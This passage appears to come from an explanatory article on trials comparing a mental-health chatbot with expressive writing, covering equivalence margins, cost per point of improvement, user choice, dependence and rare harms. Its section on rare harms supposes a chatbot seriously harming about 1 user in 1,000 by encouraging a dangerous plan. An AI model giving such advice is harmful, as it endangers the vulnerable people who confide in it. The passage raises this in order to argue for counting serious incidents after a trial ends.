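A finding of equivalence also allows for the chatbot being somewhat worse than expressive writing, which matters because the effect of expressive writing is itself small. If researchers set an equivalence margin of 0.2, a chatbot could be 0.19 standard deviations worse than expressive writing and still count as equivalent. Expressive writing's advantage over writing about a neutral topic, such as furniture, is only about 0.15, so that chatbot would help less than the neutral writing. To rule this out, researchers could set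 a margin well below 0.15, which would require thousands of participants, or add a third group that does something neutral or nothing, which usually costs less.

### Choosing between two equals

If good trials show that a chatbot and a writing page help equally, a health service can choose between them on other grounds. The page is cheaper, but fewer people may use it. In the earlier example, 60% of people used the chatbot, 20% used the page, and users of either gained 3 points each. If the chatbot costs £10 per user and the page is free, offering the chatbot to 1,000 people produces 1,200 more points of improvement than offering the page. The extra improvement costs £6,000, or £5 a point. If daily prompts raise the page's use to 50%, the chatbot produces only 300 more points, at £20 each. The service should therefore try to make the page more inviting before it pays for the chatbot.

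Another option could be to offer both the chatbot and writing. Some people hate writing to nobody, and others don't want to tell a machine about their marriage. If each group would ignore the option it dislikes, offering a choice would reach more people than either activity alone, even though neither works better for those who use it.

Equal results after two weeks may not stay equal. Someone who learns that writing helps can do it again with any pen and paper, while a chatbot user may come to depend on a product whose owner can raise the price, change the model or close it down. But people may also go back to the chatbot after their next quarrel and never try the writing again. Researchers can check which they do by asking participants, several months later, what they did the last time something upset them.

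Rare harms matter most when the benefits are equal, because there is no extra benefit to set against them. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, for example by encouraging a dangerous plan. A trial with 450 chatbot users would probably include no such case, but among 100,000 users there would be about 100. A blank page can't give dangerous advice, but it also can't detect that someone is in danger. A service that chooses the chatbot for its wider reach should keep counting serious incidents after the trial ends and compare them with those among people who write instead.

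If writing and the chatbot work equally well, someone with an ordinary problem might as well start by writing, which is free and private. They can try the chatbot if they get stuck or can't make themselves begin.
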